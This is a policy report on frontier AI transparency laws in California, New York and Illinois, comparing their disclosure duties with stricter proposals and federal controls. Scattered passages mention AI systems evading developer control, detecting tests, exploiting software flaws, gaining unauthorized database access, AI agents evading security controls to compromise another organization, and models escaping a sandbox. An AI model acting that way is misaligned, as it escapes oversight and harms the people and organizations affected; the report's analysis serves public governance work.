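# Transparency requirements in frontier AI law, and what industry opposition says about their effect

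## The laws and the companies they cover

Frontier AI laws regulate the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three US states have enacted such laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three rely mainly on transparency. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, publish a report with each new model, and notify a state agency of certain dangerous incidents. The laws contain very little about how safe a model must be before release.

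The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters of the law saw it as a first step toward reducing serious risks, while critics saw it as a burden that might hold back innovation. Both could be right, because a law can have three separate effects: it can legally constrain developers, cost them money, and reduce the risk to the public.

### Timeline and effective dates

California passed the first frontier AI transparency law. The state is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies worldwide, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

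- In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts.
- On June 17, 2025 the group released its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
- On September 29, 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
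- On December 19, 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a date that Andrews gives in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it.
- On March 27, 2026 Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows how much of the new text comes from California.
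- On July 6, 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's emergency office runs an online portal for the reports the law requires. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Secondary sources give both 2027 and 2028 as the start date for Illinois because two of the law's duties begin later than the rest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a risk-management framework from January 1, 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Every other duty starts in 2027: the report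 with each new model, incident reporting, the ban on misleading statements, whistleblower protections and annual registration with the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the registration and whistleblower rules as starting in 2027, but the statute sets no later date for the model or incident reports.

Because of this staggering, during 2027 a large developer in Illinois must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have one. The gap matters little in practice because California has required the same companies to have a framework since January 2026.

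Congress could displace state law, but the current draft federal bill had not been formally introduced by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

The three laws share one definition of the frontier models they regulate. California's act, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

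An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. Developers complete training runs of that many operations in months by using tens of thousands of processors at once.

The threshold therefore measures the computing power used to train a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. The argument for using it is that capability tends to rise with training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and points to its link with benchmark scores. A developer also knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use before training starts, which is useful because the definition of a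 frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold.

A developer must count the computation used for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behavior) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as well as the original training run. Cooley points out that this later training can push a model over the threshold even when the original run stayed below it. The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, but the amended act dropped that clause. A small model trained on a frontier model's outputs now appears to fall outside all three laws, however capable it is, unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

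Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. The first model it places above the threshold is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

Most such figures are outsiders' estimates, because many developers do not publish enough to calculate them. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and marks the number as speculative. Its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 includes the legal threshold. Epoch inferred some models' computing power from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known figures. The public therefore often cannot tell whether the law applies to a model near the threshold, although its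 developer can.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators expected the definition to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly.

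### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A business that only uses someone else's model, such as a hospital or a bank, is not a frontier developer. The status of a business that retrains or substantially modifies a frontier model is less certain, and Cooley advises such companies to check whether New York's law covers them.

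The laws then divide frontier developers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries. Revenue from any business counts, so Google's advertising income alone puts its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, above the threshold. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a new company could raise billions of dollars and train a model well past 10^26 operations without becoming a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

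Only large frontier developers have to write and publish a risk-management framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report with each new model, report critical incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the clauses that set fines for breaking these duties name only large frontier developers.

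New York's original RAISE Act set its threshold by spending rather than revenue. It covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That test would have covered well-funded companies with few sales. The revenue test is easier for outsiders to apply and spares start-ups, but it leaves out some companies that could build equally dangerous models. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

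Anyone outside the companies currently has to infer which ones are covered, because no official list exists yet. California's law does not provide for a public register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a state office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, and Illinois will keep a similar list, but neither law is in force yet.

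Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model meets the 10^26 threshold, which would mean the law covered no companies. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 contradicts that claim and is a good reason to add xAI to the list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some support for including xAI, since it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

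These five are very probably covered. Microsoft probably is too, though there is less evidence about its own models. It is less clear which other companies are covered. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and the Korean company Naver. But companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in 2023, and having one does not show that a company has trained a model above the threshold.

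### Catastrophic risk

The duties in these laws concern one category of danger, which California's act calls "catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Developing, storing, using and deploying a model all count as work with it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

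- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

An event meets the definition only if it satisfies the requirements for both the scale of the harm and the kind of incident. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the two requirements as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader than it is. Some sources, including Levi and colleagues, give New York's figure as 100 deaths or injuries. That number comes from the original RAISE Act, and the amended act uses California's figure.

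The definition is narrower than its title might suggest. It requires the damage to come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each would not count, even though they would total $2 billion. Its wording on human oversight also seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a model step by step, however great the damage, because a human is supervising the attack. The definition would cover the same attack if the model acted alone. For weapons, the model's expert help is enough, whoever is in charge.

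The act also lists three exclusions. The first is risk from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source cannot itself be a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot does not count. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate clause provides that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so a stock market crash would not by itself reach the $1 billion mark.

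### Disclosure duties and conduct duties

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report something, while a conduct duty is a legal duty to act or refrain from acting, such as by testing a model or keeping it off the market. Both can address the same danger but require very different things of a developer.

One plain disclosure duty requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must state, among other things, the model's intended uses. The developer may intend any lawful uses, and it meets this part of the duty by publishing them.

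As Cooley notes, the original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Even a developer that openly disclosed the danger would have had to withhold the model. The March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition.

Some duties of conduct remain, such as the ban in California and Illinois on retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, and the annual audit in Illinois. These rules serve mainly to get information out of the company or to check that information. A developer's duty to follow its own framework is harder to classify, because the state can penalize a breach but the developer writes the terms. None of the three laws sets a level of risk above which a developer must not release a model.

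That outcome fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of state and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that matched what the industry already did had become law.

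## Why legislators chose disclosure

Legislators settled for disclosure after governors rejected their prohibitions on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The legislatures had passed these prohibitions in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

The case for disclosure came mainly from the experts Newsom convened after his veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. Three weeks later Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He credited the group's recommendations in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

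The argument has five premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than the state does.
2. The technology changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules.
3. Acting early risks bad rules, and waiting risks harm.
4. Disclosure produces the evidence that legislators need for later rules.
5. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks, so a duty to publish costs them little.

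On this view, a state should therefore make developers disclose first and decide later what else to require. Some evidence supports each premise, but each also faces an objection that would favor a different kind of law.

### What developers know

According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. The public sees much less. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards against those risks, and 15% for a model's effects once people were using it. This lack of information also makes it harder for the state to buy AI systems, write rules for them and decide which companies to investigate. Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers.

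The information gap between AI companies and the state is at least as good an argument for inspection as for disclosure, because a company that knows more than the state can choose what the state learns. The working group pointed to tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking, and concluded that transparency is insufficient without independent checks. SB 53 lost its main check of that kind when its drafters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

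Developers' knowledge is limited too. The group called methods for testing models immature and noted that models can often detect a test, which could lead testers to underestimate the danger. A developer could therefore publish a reassuring result in good faith and be wrong. Publishing it at least gives outside researchers a chance to find the mistake.

### Whether rules can keep up

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. For example, at the time of Newsom's veto, developers had mostly improved models by using more computing power in training. By the time of the California report nine months later, in mid-2025, they were also gaining a lot from inference scaling, which means using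 more computing power while a model works on an answer. A detailed safety rule from 2024 could easily have missed that change, whereas developers under a disclosure duty describe whatever methods they currently use.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it doesn't count against every duty of conduct. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models didn't specify any test or technique, so it could have applied to a model built in 2024 or 2034. Its weakness was that developers could not be sure in advance what a court would consider unreasonable.

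Legislators can also let an agency update the rules. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to change which models the law covered. Only the Legislature can change the threshold in SB 53, the disclosure law that replaced SB 1047, so updating which models it covers takes longer.

Bommasani and colleagues offer their own counterexample, California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches and hasn't stopped builders from building houses. But they credit "significant trial and error" for the code's balance between safety and output, and trial and error is a poor method when a single error could kill many people.

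### The evidence dilemma

The phrase "evidence dilemma" comes from the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. Expert opinion in 2025 did little to resolve the dilemma, because some experts thought societal-scale harm from AI was decades away and others thought it could come within months.

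Disclosure requirements let the state act at once, and they do little damage if fears about AI prove exaggerated. But they can leave the public no safer than waiting would, because a developer can meet its duty to disclose by accurately describing a dangerous model without making it any less dangerous. If a disaster happens before legislators write rules based on the disclosures, the public bears the loss.

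The California report includes an argument for acting sooner, based on the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. The review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global economic output a year, while inaction would cost 5% to 20%. When waiting costs that much more than acting, uncertainty is a weak reason to wait. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so the example illustrates the argument but doesn't settle it.

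The evidence has also grown. The working group noted that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes risks that were once hypothetical as serious and documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Legislators now have evidence of the danger from cyberattacks, at least, but they may still lack evidence about which rules would reduce it.

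### Evidence for later rules

Ziosi and co-authors present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Developers design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them. Outsiders can compare a company's plan with its report on each new model, and the state learns from incident reports where something went wrong. Legislators can then base stricter rules on what they have learned. SB 53's findings describe a similar aim of following the frontier of AI research and alerting policymakers and the public to its dangers.

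How well disclosure works depends on the quality of the information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. It also warned that companies' existing model reports vary so much in depth that readers may wrongly conclude that one model is safer than another. Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so the state may never learn of some near misses that could have helped it foresee a disaster.

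On December 7, 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California lawmakers introduced several much stricter bills, including AB 1 and SB 27. The pressure for them seems to have come mostly from sources other than disclosure, though supporters of disclosure could count the bills as an early sign that it can lead to rules. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, pointed to public incidents, including one in which hundreds of AI agents evaded security controls and compromised another organization's infrastructure. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on AB 1 and SB 27, traces the two bills to a recent report by Newsom's administration. SB 53's formal channel for informing legislators is an annual summary of incident reports, and the first is not due until January 2027.

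### The cost to developers

When Wiener expanded SB 53, he said it would turn voluntary commitments into law. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. Publishing a document it has already written is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also lets a developer put the required information in the model report it already issues.

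A law that costs companies little because they already comply may not change much. Senator Scott Wiener's answer to this objection was that the law would create a level playing field. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival speeds up, or never make one, but a statute binds every developer it covers. On this argument, the law helps by preventing backsliding and by reaching companies that have promised less. That benefit would be hard to see in a year when the leading companies kept publishing anyway.

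### Disclosure as the law that could pass

Legislators may also have chosen disclosure because nothing stronger could pass. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 gave up safety and liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill's drafters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns.

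Legislators following the working group's reasoning would have had good cause to keep the parts that make disclosure more reliable. Instead, they dropped the audits, narrowed the incident reports, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Politics therefore explains the law's weakness better than the working group's premises do, though those premises may explain why California chose a disclosure law.

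Newsom's veto message supports the same reading. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties on an even narrower group, companies with high revenue. He had also asked for rules based on empirical evidence, and a law designed to gather evidence meets that request better. Still, the biggest difference between the two bills was how much they required of developers.

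The political explanation also fits the CSIS finding that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones became law. The survey compared nine sets of rules and commitments, six of them state bills. All nine included a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Six bills are a small sample, and their outcomes are better evidence of what legislators could agree on than of what works. Illinois enacted the mandatory audit that California and New York had dropped, so what legislators would accept differed between states.

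### What the alternatives would compel

The alternatives differ most in who decides whether a model is safe enough.

| Approach | What a developer would have to do | Who decides whether a model is safe enough | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53) | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents | The developer | In force |
| Safety duties (SB 1047) | Take reasonable measures against critical harm; keep a shutdown capability; withhold unreasonably risky models | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Vetoed in 2024 |
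| State evaluators (AB 1) | Address severe threats before using or releasing a model; accept evaluators; obey suspension orders | The developer, unless the state overrules it | Bill before the Legislature |
| Limits on computing power (SB 27) | Limit the computing power used for AI research; delay internal use of new models | No one, model by model; the state controls the pace | Bill before the Legislature |
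| Licensing | Obtain permission before release | The licensing authority | Not law in any of the three states |

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a covered model, a developer had to have cybersecurity safeguards and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model.

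The bill also penalized developers whose models caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits were $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. SB 53 allows fines when a developer breaks its disclosure duties or its own framework, but it creates no separate penalty for harm caused by a model.

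In July 2026, a month after the CSIS survey ended, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress revived the idea of shutdown duties by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such a duty works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so it would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

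Licensing would go further than SB 1047 by requiring an official's approval before a developer could release a model. SB 1047 would have let the developer release it on its own judgment and risk a lawsuit. OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. The developers' information advantage is a problem for licensing too, because a regulator that knows less than the applicant may approve dangerous models or delay safe ones.

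AB 1 would keep SB 53's disclosure duties, place state-assigned evaluators with large developers, and let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. It would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz supports the bill, saying it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

SB 27 aims to slow AI development itself, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main limits, both starting on April 1, 2027. They would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The first would cap the share of a developer's computing power that can go to AI research, including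 training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would make a developer wait before using a new model to automate that research, though it could still sell access to the model, test it and use it for safety work in the meantime.

The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the delay blank. Lifland and colleagues hope it could gain about a year, which they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms more telling. The limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller models that have become nearly as good as larger ones. Developers could also choose how to measure their computing power, and independent checks of their figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

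That last problem shows that limits on conduct can depend on disclosure. SB 27 would require developers to report regularly and publicly on how they divide their computing power, because the state cannot enforce a cap without that information.

Other proposals fall outside this range. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models. Newsom similarly complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Regulating by sector would shift some duties to businesses such as hospitals and banks, but it would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control before any customer uses it. Other proposals are stricter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a proposal for a temporary moratorium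 on self-improving AI, and a federal bill would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Federal access and export controls

Since June 2026, the federal government has had more oversight of some new models than any state disclosure law provides. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Federal testers already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that spring.

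On June 12 the government went beyond voluntary access and used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

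This federal power now probably constrains a developer's decision to release one of the most advanced models more than the state disclosure laws do. SB 53 does not authorize California to inspect a model before release or to order its withdrawal because it is dangerous.

Disclosure remains the main source of information for everyone outside the government. Conner notes that the administration had not published its framework by October 2026, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the executive order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a useful foundation for regulation but faults it for not making the system mandatory. A later president could revoke the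 order, whereas repealing SB 53 would take another statute.

Even some supporters of disclosure now consider it insufficient by itself. AEI calls transparency a starting point, and the Carnegie report says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It calls for more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Some of these supporters helped design the approach they are defending. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California and Carnegie reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group, has since joined Anthropic.

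## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

California's act requires four main disclosures. Developers must publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model, and send the other two to the state in confidence.

| Disclosure in California | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
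| Transparency report | All frontier developers; only large ones add risk summaries | Before or at a model's release | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state; in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority |

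The confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website. The text of the act, which AGORA reproduces, requires the developer to describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework;
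2. setting thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
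7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act sets the subjects, but the developer decides what to write about each and must then follow what it has written. A developer could set its danger thresholds high or low and comply either way. The fifth subject does not require anyone to hire outside testers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, describes this subject as a policy commitment that developers define for themselves.

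The act is also vague about how much detail a developer must give. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A short paragraph on each subject might therefore satisfy California but not New York.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore loosen a safeguard first and explain the decision up to a month later.

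### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report has seven basic items, most of which would fit on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

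A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The act sets no minimum length for these summaries and does not require the underlying test data. A reader may learn that a model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but not what the questions were or how hard the testers tried to get answers.

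The duty to publish depends on whether a developer "deploys" a model, which means letting anyone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a release to a few chosen companies appears to count. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing or development does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff.

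A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for months without publishing a report on it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider this a serious gap. They point out that developers are likely to be the first users of their own models and may run them with fewer safeguards than they apply to public versions.

Developers also have some control over how often they report, because the act does not define a "substantially modified" version of a model. Companies update their models frequently, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

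### Summaries of risk from internal use

The act partly fills the gap on internal models by requiring a confidential report. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

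Because the duty is to summarize "any" assessment, a developer that makes none has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum standards. California offsets this a little by requiring the framework to cover internal use, but the developer still chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess the risk.

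Cal OES must restrict these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law lets the state share both. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and the federal government has more expertise to act on it.

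### Reports of critical safety incidents

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

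According to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. But this deadline covers only events that count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require some harm to have happened already, so a model that was about to injure someone for the first time might not trigger either deadline.

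Federal reporting could replace the state reports. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and a developer that complies with it would not have to report separately to California. New York has a similar rule but would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

### What the public does not see

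Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, a developer could publish the result of a test on dangerous pathogens but remove the test questions, which might help an attacker. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

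The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves evidence in case an investigator needs to check whether a redaction was justified. It does not have to send this information to the state routinely, so Cal OES normally reads the same redacted framework as everyone else.

Californians can normally request copies of state agencies' documents under the California Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowers. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own account.

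Cal OES will send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes identifying details, rather than the incident reports themselves. This may be difficult to do well because the act covers so few companies. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, a summary detailed enough to inform legislators could also reveal which company was involved. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this secrecy with the state's data breach rules, which require hacked companies to disclose the breach publicly.

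### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and that legislators negotiated the stricter terms.

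New York's "reasonable belief" standard may matter more than its shorter deadline. In California, a company still investigating a suspicious event could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. In New York, it could not wait until it was certain if the facts already supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office may be able to require additional reports, including more information after an incident. New York could therefore expand its disclosure duties without a new statute. Cal OES's only rulemaking power under SB 53 is to designate federal reporting standards.

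Large frontier developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact people, but does not cover the risks of the company's models.

Illinois also uses a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. Developers there must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's text adds two things that outsiders may find useful:

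- Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier for researchers to compare models.
- Once the annual audits begin in 2028, a developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The public will then see an outsider's judgment of whether the company followed the rules.

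### The EU Code of Practice

Under the European Union's rules, developers give much more of the detail to the regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the act.

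A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives its full, unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of finalizing it. It also submits a full report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model in Europe. The report must document the developer's risk assessment and safeguards and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can redact the report only if national security law requires it.

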